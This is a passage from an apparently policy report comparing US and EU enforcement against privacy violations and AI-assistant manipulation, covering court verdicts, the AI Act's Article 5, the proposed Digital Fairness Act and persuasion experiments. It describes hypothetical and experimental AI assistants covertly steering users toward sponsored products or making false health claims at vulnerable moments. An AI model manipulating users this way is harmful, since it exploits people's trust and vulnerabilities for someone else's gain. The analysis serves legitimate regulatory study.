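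| Illinois users and Facebook, facial recognition | April 2015 to February 2021 | 70 | $650 million | Yes, in 2022 | Facebook shut the system in November 2021 |
| Flo users and Meta, health data | January 2021 to August 2025 | 54 | No final award found | No | Flo had stopped sharing in 2019 |
| App users and Google, activity tracking | July 2020 to September 2025 | 62 | $426 million | No, Google plans to appeal | Judge refused to order any |
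| New Mexico and Meta, false statements | 2021 to September 2026 | 57 to 69 | $25 billion | No, Meta plans to appeal | None so far |

These famous cases went well for the plaintiffs, so they make American enforcement look more successful than it is. Courts derailed the District of Columbia's cases over Cambridge Analytica for years before an appeals court revived them in 2025, according to Kint's *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (2026).

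California has its own privacy law, but settlements under it are much smaller. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that it ignored opt-outs and gave advertisers the titles of articles people read, some of which suggested a diagnosis. It also agreed to stop sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis. This is a useful precedent for assistants because California treated what someone read about as health information, even though nobody had confirmed the reader was ill.

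The Illinois case against Facebook is the best evidence that a privacy lawsuit changed a large company's conduct. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting a faceprint or voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Facebook settled, then shut down its facial recognition system worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints. It cited uncertainty about regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several. Facebook could also give up facial recognition without losing much advertising revenue, so the case is a weaker guide to what it would do about chats.

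### Fixed damages

The two jury verdicts of 2025 show how much an award depends on the way a law calculates damages. In one case, Google kept collecting people's data through code in other companies' apps after they had switched off a setting called Web & App Activity. The jury found two privacy violations and awarded $425,651,947 in compensation, while the plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion. The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026) puts the class at 98 million users, so the award comes to $4.34 each.

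The users then asked the judge to make Google give up $2.36 billion in alleged profits and stop the practice. The judge refused both requests in *Rodriguez v. Google* (2026) and found that the users had not shown the future irreparable harm needed for a permanent injunction. In late August 2026, the judge also rejected Google's second attempt to overturn the verdict, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026).

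In the other case, the period-tracking app Flo had sent users' data to Meta through tracking code. A jury found that Meta had violated California's wiretapping law, which allows $5,000 in damages without proof of how much harm each person suffered. The class might include 1.6 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At $5,000 each, Meta would owe $8 billion, which is almost 19 times the Google award, for a class about one-sixtieth the size.

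This possibility gives defendants a strong reason to settle. A company with a 10% chance of losing $8 billion has an expected loss of $800 million before legal fees. Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry settled the same case for a total of $59.5 million. In October 2026 the judge said he would approve those settlements, though he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

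Flo ended the original data sharing in early 2019, after a newspaper exposed it and two years before the FTC required Flo to get permission for such sharing, so neither the verdict nor the settlements stopped it. But the case may deter other companies, and similar lawsuits have followed. A California judge recently allowed Facebook users to sue Meta as a group over tracking code on healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

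### When the money arrives

American settlements lead to payment sooner than European fines, but contested American cases take about as long. The FTC and Texas reached their settlements in 16 to 39 months. The three jury cases took roughly as long as Ireland's decisions against Meta, which took 55 months, and none appears to have produced a payment from the company that went to trial. Illinois users waited about seven years after the first lawsuit for their payments, partly because of an appeal against the settlement.

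The advantage therefore comes from settling. A company that settles gives up its appeal, while in Ireland it can appeal and keep the money. Large fixed damages encourage companies to settle, but once the possible total reaches many billions, a company may have more to gain from fighting, as Meta did in New Mexico.

New Mexico's law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The jury found 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders misleading, then multiplied them by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) puts the result at 43,899,720 violations, which made the maximum penalty about $219 billion. The judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

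Experts think Meta has a good chance of reducing the $25 billion New Mexico penalty further. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), law professor Peter Ormerod says the weakest point is that the state didn't prove who saw each statement. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, which would cut the penalty by over $21 billion.

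This time, however, delay is expensive, because the penalty grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, or $3.75 billion in the first year (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Even if Meta earned 8% on the money during an appeal, losing would cost it a net $1.75 billion a year. Europe could adopt this kind of annual increase without adopting anything else from American litigation.

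### Uneven penalties

Other states accepted far less over the same scandal. Kint found that 46 states and two territories settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for $459.3 million in August 2026, as part of a much larger settlement about child safety. New Mexico's judgment is 54 times that total. In exchange for the payments, the settlement released Meta even from claims based on facts nobody yet knows. Such settlements bring in money but produce no court ruling on whether the conduct was legal.

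The amounts are hard to defend as a measure of harm when one state wins $25 billion and 46 others share less than half a billion. Eric Goldman, another law professor, asked about the New Mexico count, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Illinois faced a similar problem in 2023, when its highest court held that every scan of a worker's fingerprint could count as a separate violation. White Castle, the burger chain in that case, estimated its possible damages at $17 billion. The following year, the state legislature limited each person to one recovery.

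Damages of $5,000 for every ordinary chat would deter too much, because an assistant's operator might remove useful memory features or leave a state. But an award of $4 per user, paid years later and without an order to stop, is unlikely to deter a company that earns more than that from each user's data. Limiting damages to one payment per person, large enough to exceed the company's gain, would address both problems.

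### Persuasion without a false promise

Suppose an assistant's operator discloses that it earns commissions and that its assistant recommends partners' products. The assistant then uses a user's month of insomnia to persuade her to buy a partner's mattress, and everything it tells her is true. A deception case would probably fail. The FTC or a state could bring one if the operator hid the commission or had promised that advertisers did not influence answers.

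Most of the other successful routes would not help her either:

- Wiretapping law mainly applies when someone records a conversation without the necessary consent. It could cover another company's tracking code in the assistant, but she knows the operator receives her messages.
- Biometric law could cover a voiceprint collected without consent. It doesn't cover what she says about her sleep.
- The Google verdict concerned data collected after people had used a setting to refuse. Someone who had accepted personalization would have a much weaker claim.

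An unfairness claim doesn't require a false promise, so it is the FTC's best route. The FTC would have to show that the persuasion caused substantial injury, which can mean a small loss to many people, and that users could not reasonably have avoided it. If an assistant persuaded a user to buy a mattress, its operator would reply that she could have compared mattresses elsewhere. State laws in Texas and New Mexico also prohibit taking advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge or capacity to a "grossly unfair" degree. That could cover a sale to someone in a crisis, but probably not an ordinary mattress sale.

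Because enforcement relies on deception claims, it also rewards companies for promising less. A competitor that doesn't copy OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing answers has fewer promises to break.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Because states have won many of the largest sums, a federal law that overrode state laws could greatly weaken enforcement. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly regulating it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A president can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but generally needs Congress to override them.

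Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026. In June, two House members released a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but negotiations had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the elections could make a federal standard more likely.

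A bill's wording will matter more than whether it is called preemption. A ban on state laws about developing models would probably leave general consumer protection, wiretapping and biometric laws in place, since none of them is about AI development. It might also leave in place a state law on how assistants may advertise. A ban on any state law that restricts what an AI system tells its users would be much more damaging, because it could block new state rules on persuasion while federal law still depends mostly on showing that a company made false promises.

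## What the rules on AI manipulation require and who enforces them

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems even if the company has made no false promise, so it covers conduct that an American deception case would miss. The maximum fine is also higher than under the GDPR, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. In the earlier example, the operator that used old chats for advertising could be fined as much as it gained only if its turnover were at least about €76 billion under Article 5, compared with €133 billion under the GDPR.

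However, the European Commission describes the practices prohibited by Article 5 as a "very limited set of particularly harmful uses" of AI, and they do not include ordinary advertising.

### The elements of Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines explain both provisions but do not bind the courts. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, an authority must establish that a system used a prohibited technique or exploited a vulnerability, that someone's behavior was materially distorted, that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, and that there is a plausible causal link between them.

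The techniques can be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, matter little for an assistant that communicates in text. Manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation, and they count even if the person notices them but can't resist. An assistant that waited to make a sales pitch until 3 a.m., when a sleepless user was most worn down, would probably qualify. Deceptive techniques mislead people in ways that undermine their free choice. A model's accidental false statement doesn't count, as long as the company has warned users that such errors can happen.

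Article 5 can apply even if a company did not intend to manipulate anyone. The company could train an assistant to increase sales, and the model could learn to pressure tired people without any employee deciding that it should. Article 5 would still apply unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions.

Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, under which an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to influence the average consumer. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer may be a poor standard for judging a message adapted to one individual.

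The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it must be significant. Authorities consider how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effects on individuals must still be significant in each case. An assistant that cost ten million people €20 each might therefore fall outside Article 5, despite a total loss of €200 million. The FTC could add up such small losses in an unfairness case.

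Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The guidelines' examples include an algorithm that targets people in low-income areas with ads for predatory financial products and, closer to an assistant, a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacity of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. A month of insomnia is probably not a disability, and working nights is not in itself an economic vulnerability. Article 5(1)(a) can still apply when someone is vulnerable for a reason outside the list, such as exhaustion.

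The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to three things an assistant might do to the sleepless user.

| What the assistant does | Technique | Distortion | Significant harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a labeled mattress ad chosen from her chats | None | Unlikely | No | Not prohibited |
| Recommends a partner's mattress and hides the commission | Probably deceptive | Likely, if she would have bought another one | Unlikely | Probably not prohibited |
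| Falsely tells her at 3 a.m. that only a €6,000 sleep program can prevent brain damage, so she borrows the money and stops seeing her doctor | Deceptive and manipulative | Yes | Yes, financial and possibly physical | Prohibited |

The hidden commission probably violates consumer law, but Article 5 doesn't cover it because the harm is too easy to reverse. People who buy online in the EU can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days, and the CJEU held in 2019 that they may return a mattress even after removing its protective film.

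The labeled ad is ordinary personalized advertising. The guidelines treat advertising as lawful persuasion if it is transparent and accurate, even when it appeals to emotions. Using her chats to choose the ad doesn't change this, because Article 5 regulates the influence, not the data behind it. Complying with the GDPR also helps a company defend itself, so a fair consent screen could be evidence against a charge of manipulation. It should not be decisive, because a person can agree to the use of her data without agreeing to be deceived.

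Article 5 would probably allow even the secret promotion in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, because getting a slightly worse free book does not cause significant harm.

### The timetable and the absence of known cases

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules on fines since 2 August 2025. For the following year, enforcement depended mostly on national authorities, which many governments were late to appoint. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act alongside them, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

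New transparency duties started on the same day. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and companies must label deepfakes. These duties do little for the sleepless user, who already knows she is talking to software. They don't require an assistant to tell her that it is trying to persuade her, or which of her earlier chats it is using to do so.

The AI Office also gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie AI assistants. Companies with the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation. An assistant that could sway millions of voters might pose such a risk, unlike one that exaggerates the quality of a mattress.

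The Commission named no case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) when it announced the start of enforcement, and no national case has become widely known. Authorities can investigate without announcing it, so some cases may exist. By early December 2026, Article 5 had applied for 22 months, though the AI Office had been enforcing it for only four. France fined Google within eight months of the GDPR taking effect, but that case concerned a consent screen that anyone could inspect.

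### Who would act against an assistant

The Commission makes the AI Office responsible for enforcing Article 5 when the same company provides both an AI system and its general-purpose model, or when the system is built into a very large platform or search engine designated under the DSA. National authorities handle most other systems.

The original AI Act gave the AI Office some power over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the office solely responsible for these systems. The proposal was in the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the half on cookies. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) described the omnibus as finalized in August, and the division of work the Commission announced that month matches the proposal.

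ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's Gemini all run on their own companies' models, so the AI Office would handle an Article 5 case against any of them. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine and Meta AI's place inside Facebook and Instagram also point to the AI Office. Responsibility for Microsoft's Copilot is less clear. To the extent that Copilot runs on OpenAI's models, a national authority might be responsible, except where it is built into Bing, which the Commission has also designated.

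These cases therefore avoid the lead authority, where most of the delay in the Irish cases occurred. National authorities can also act in their own countries without one. If nobody objects within 30 days to a measure against an Article 5 violation, the measure counts as justified across the EU. Norway took a similar route against Meta but had to prove urgency.

The sleepless user's experience could still lead to three separate cases. A complaint that the operator used her insomnia to choose ads would go to the lead authority under the GDPR, which for Meta is the Irish data protection authority. The AI Office would consider whether the assistant manipulated her, and a national consumer authority would consider the hidden commission. In each case, the company could argue that the matter belongs with one of the other authorities.

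She would also have less power to force a decision, because the AI Act does not give people the GDPR's right to sue an authority that fails to handle their complaint, a right noyb has relied on heavily. The AI Office does have an online complaint tool, but collective lawsuits, which consumer organizations can bring over AI Act violations, may prove more useful.

### How fast the Commission has enforced the DSA

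The AI Office has no enforcement record yet, but the Commission has enforced the DSA against the largest platforms since 2023. It had concluded all or part of four cases by the end of 2025.

| Case | Formal opening | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the feature, August 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress, several duties | March 2024 | Binding commitments on some of them, June 2025 | 15 |
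| TikTok, ad repository | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| X, deceptive checkmarks, ad repository and data for researchers | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 24 |

The Commission's median is about 18 months, almost three times as fast as Ireland, which took 52 months from opening its Facebook inquiry to its decision. This comparison makes the Commission look somewhat faster than it is, because its slowest cases are missing. The Commission opened a case about children on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 and didn't reach preliminary findings until April 2026. The count also starts when the Commission opens a case, which can be long after a complaint. For instance, the complaint about X's ad targeting had apparently waited 16 months without a decision.

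The X case is the most useful precedent because it applied the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces. X sold a blue checkmark that people had learned to read as a sign of verified identity. The decision took two years even though everyone could see the checkmark. An authority investigating private conversations with an assistant would have to gather far more evidence, though commitments from the company could shorten the case, as they did for TikTok.

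Once the Commission has made a decision, it is in a stronger position than Ireland's regulator. An appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend the decision, and a company that wants to delay paying a fine during the appeal normally has to provide a bank guarantee.

However, the ban the Commission used against X applies only to online platforms, so it may not cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine.

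### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would close that gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly. The Commission needs such a law to enforce the rules itself. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains that the Commission can currently only coordinate national consumer authorities.

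Article 10 would prohibit traders from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording comes from the DSA but applies to all traders. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, Article 10 wouldn't require significant harm, so an authority could act against an assistant that manipulated people into buying ordinary mattresses, even if every buyer could return them.

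Companies would probably dispute whether an assistant's answer is part of its "interface", because a sentence that the model writes for one person is less obviously a matter of design than a button is. The current bans on misleading and aggressive practices would carry over into the new law and cover the answer anyway, but an authority relying on them would have to assess each practice under more general tests.

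The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. If it found that assistants commonly used a trick in conversation, it might be able to ban that trick within months instead of years.

**Personalization.** Article 12 would prohibit ads based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. The DSA already applies these rules to online platforms, and the new law would extend them to other traders, which would settle most of the doubt about whether the rules cover assistants. An operator could not use the sleepless user's insomnia to choose an ad, but it could still use the fact that she works night shifts.

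In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Article 12 omits that ban, which would have come closest to a rule against personalized persuasion. Article 13 protects vulnerable consumers as well as minors, but only against harmful personalized prices.

**AI agents.** Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. Users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some purchases or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user chose. Suppose a user lets an agent buy bedding for up to €500 without asking. The agent could buy a mattress on its own if its provider is funded by subscriptions, but would have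 to disclose the payment and ask first if the mattress company paid the provider a commission.

The law firm William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The duty would give operators a good reason to turn down commissions, because an agent that keeps interrupting is less convenient. The disclosure itself may achieve less, since a warning and a "Sponsored" label made little difference to what people chose in the e-book experiment. Article 26 also appears not to cover assistants that recommend products but can't buy them.

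The Commission could investigate large cross-border violations and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Under current consumer law, such violations must affect two-thirds of member states with two-thirds of the EU's population, a threshold any popular assistant would reach. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine national authorities could impose would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Article 29 prohibits designs that undermine compliance with the new rules. Such a rule might have helped regulators challenge Meta's successive consent screens, although someone would still have had to prove that each new screen circumvented the law.

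Most of the Commission's new powers are in a companion proposal, COM(2026) 1120, which would replace the EU's regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities. A second companion proposal, COM(2026) 1110, would simplify the Consumer Rights Directive and amend the ePrivacy Directive. The package also depends on the EU KIDS Act, a proposal on minors' online safety that the Commission adopted on 17 September 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Digital Fairness Act would not require traders to collect more data to identify minors, and would leave age checks to the KIDS Act.

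### Supporters and critics

Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing laws (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*). Busch also thinks its rules on shopping agents fill a gap that the DSA and the AI Act left open. Some businesses complain that the proposal overlaps with those laws. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, replied that "we are making it harder to do business unfairly" (Foo and Biesemans, 2026, *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices*). The DSA would prevail where it conflicts with the proposal, which partly answers the complaint, but companies would still face several authorities.

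*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by EDRi adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), offers the most useful criticism. It supports the list of banned designs but objects to Article 17, which covers features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The article would mainly require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in.

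Domínguez de Olazábal expects the off switches to end up like cookie banners. This is plausible, because few banners meet even minimal requirements, and a company that profits from a feature has little reason to make its off switch easy to find.

The critics disagree about the proposal's definition of vulnerability. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal considers the test too demanding, because exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to pressure. Under this wording, a month of insomnia might qualify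 but a single bad night almost certainly would not, although an assistant could take advantage of either.

Sibony and colleagues also want to extend the Commission's power to update the blacklist so that it covers offline practices. They leave open whether the rules on AI agents and personalized prices would protect consumers well. The proposal is not a general ban on personalized persuasion, and neither analysis describes it as one.

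### When the Digital Fairness Act could apply

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text first. Earlier EU laws on digital companies give a rough idea of how long that takes. The Digital Markets Act and the DSA each took 23 months from proposal to entry into force, the political advertising regulation took 28, the AI Act 39 and the GDPR 52.

If the Digital Fairness Act takes the median of 28 months, it would enter into force in March 2029 and, under the proposal, apply 12 months later, in March 2030. At the speed of the DSA, it would apply in October 2029. At the speed of the GDPR, it would enter into force in March 2031 and apply in March 2032.

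Busch and colleagues cite a timeline in which the law is fully binding by 2030 at the latest. That date is closer to the middle of the range than to its end. The European elections of June 2029 could delay the law by months if negotiators have not finished by then, and governments may ask for more than 12 months to prepare. The five laws also don't include any proposals that failed, such as the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission proposed in 2017 and gave up on eight years later.

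### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster by regulating a narrower product: companion chatbots, which are designed or able to sustain something like a personal relationship with the user. Most of the new laws respond to fears about suicide and children rather than about advertising.

| Law | What it requires | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243, since January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI if people could mistake it for a human, a suicide prevention protocol, and break reminders every three hours for known minors | Anyone the violation injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
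| New York, companion law, since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah, HB 452, since May 2025 | Labels on ads in mental health chatbots, and no use of what people type to choose or adapt ads | The state's consumer protection agency, for up to $2,500 per violation |

A general assistant might count as a companion under California's SB 243, because the definition depends partly on whether the system can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The law excludes chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. Its private right to sue is the strongest enforcement tool in the table, and the fixed $1,000 could add up to a large sum in a class action. But people can sue only over violations of the duties in the law, so if an assistant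 used a lonely user's trust to sell her a mattress, SB 243 would not by itself give her a claim.

Utah's law comes much closer to regulating personalized persuasion. A company may not use what someone tells a mental health chatbot to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. This would stop the mattress ad without anyone having to prove manipulation or harm. But the law covers an assistant only if the company presents it as able to provide therapy, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. If the sleepless user asked an ordinary assistant the same questions about her sleep, the company could argue that the law does not apply.

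## Why personalized persuasion is harder to prove than unlawful data use

A company's records can show whether it broke Utah's ban on using what people type to choose ads. A case under Article 5 of the EU AI Act also depends on whether a technique changes people's decisions. No record shows what those people would have decided without it, so the authority needs to compare them with people who did not face the same persuasion.

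### What a log can prove

Researchers can detect some data use from outside by recording what a browser sends. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Three sent readable text from the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what visitors did. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chat services, including some for health and legal advice, and found that 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent users' exact words.

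These recordings prove that data left the site, but not that consent was missing. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie prompt, so a company could argue that they had consented. A regulator could answer that argument by repeating the test and refusing every prompt.

Recordings also miss what happens on the operator's own servers. Jazlan and colleagues saw no contact with outside companies from Gemini or Meta AI, and Copilot sent its Clarity data through Microsoft's own web address. If an operator uses chats to sell its own ads, the regulator needs the operator's internal logs, which can show whether the advertising system read a user's old chats and whether the user had agreed to this. The GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, so a missing consent record counts against the company.

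A complete conversation log proves much less about manipulation. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot's most effective techniques appeared to be adding caveats about unsponsored books and describing them flatly. An assistant could likewise tell the sleepless user that a rival mattress "may feel warm to some people" and mention no drawback of its partner's mattress. Every sentence might be true, so the regulator would have to find out how the assistant describes both mattresses when nobody is paying it, and then whether the difference changed her choice.

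She is also unlikely to complain, because people often don't notice this kind of promotion. When the e-book chatbot openly tried to persuade people, only 22.3% reported any bias. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, 49% noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them. People found answers with undisclosed ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads.

Harm is also hard to show. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Some people evidently felt misled, but a company could point out that most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

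### How strongly AI persuades

The largest effects come from experiments in which people agree to discuss a topic the researchers chose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Top competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

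The AI seems to win by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could hardly tell which claims were false. This makes manipulation harder to prove, because a long list of factual claims looks like ordinary argument until somebody checks them.

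Among people who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A regulator that began surveying users two years into an investigation might find little remaining effect.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built an assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

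The researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero, but an index of three questions showed a small shift.

The difference arose partly because the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. But even among people who did, views shifted only about a fifth as much as among those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained discussion. The group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

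These results are reassuring about covert political persuasion, but much less so about shopping. People rarely ask an assistant about basic income, but when they ask which mattress to buy, it has a direct opportunity to influence the purchase. In the e-book experiment, a chatbot that concealed its persuasion still raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary search.

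### What personal data adds

To show that a user's history made an assistant more persuasive, a regulator would need to compare that assistant with an otherwise identical one that knew nothing about the user. Few experiments isolate the effect of personal information, and their results disagree.

The estimate of personalization's effect based on the most data is among the smallest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers 91,000 persuasive conversations, found that giving the model information about the user increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). By contrast, a 2024 study led by the psychologist Sandra Matz found that messages matched to people's personality or politics were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate.

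*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was 81.7% more likely than human debaters to increase an opponent's agreement. This figure combines the effect of the personal details with the effect of using AI at all.

Personalization can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised donations in only one of its two studies. In both studies, appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An assistant that mistook a user's question about her mother's insomnia for one about her own might therefore sell fewer mattresses than one that didn't personalize its pitch.

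The studies probably disagree partly because "personalization" can mean adding someone's age and politics to a prompt or rewriting a message around their personality. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's own conversations, which a commercial assistant may have. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, comes closest. It followed 992 people for five days, some of whom used a model that remembered earlier sessions, but it did not involve selling them anything. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalization, although personalization did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

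A few personal facts seem to make an already persuasive model only slightly more persuasive. The effect of a long and intimate chat history is unknown.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose half of an assistant's users would buy a certain product anyway, and a regulator wants to know whether a practice changes that share. It compares a group exposed to the practice with one that is not. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

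People per group = 16 × 0.25 / *d*²

*d* is the change in the share, so 1 percentage point is 0.01. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which measures how much a yes-or-no outcome near 50% varies by chance. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Change to detect | People per group | Experiment with a result or target of this size |
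|---|---|---|
| 21 points | About 90 | One open conversation about basic income |
| 10 points | 400 | The e-book experiment's target when choosing its group sizes |
| 1 point | 40,000 | Eight weeks of covert argument |
| 0.43 points | About 216,000 | Average effect of adding personal data |

The figures illustrate scale and are not a reanalysis of these studies. Researchers need fewer people if they measure each person's opinion beforehand and use a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer, as Velez and colleagues did for their index. Even then, an effect half as large requires four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

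Small effects can still matter. If 200 million people each ask an assistant for one recommendation in a year, a 1-point shift changes 2 million purchases. If each costs the buyer €30 more, users lose €60 million. A 1-point shift could also decide a close election, though Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect on a subject voters already care about.

Even proof of an average effect doesn't identify who was affected. If a practice raises the share of users who buy from 50% to 51%, only about one buyer in 51 bought because of it, so any particular buyer would probably have bought anyway. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of users chose a sponsored book when the chatbot actively persuaded them, compared with 26.8% when it only listed sponsored books first. If the persuasion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, about 56% of those who chose one did so because of it. An individual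 could plausibly win a lawsuit over an effect that large, but not over a 1-point shift.

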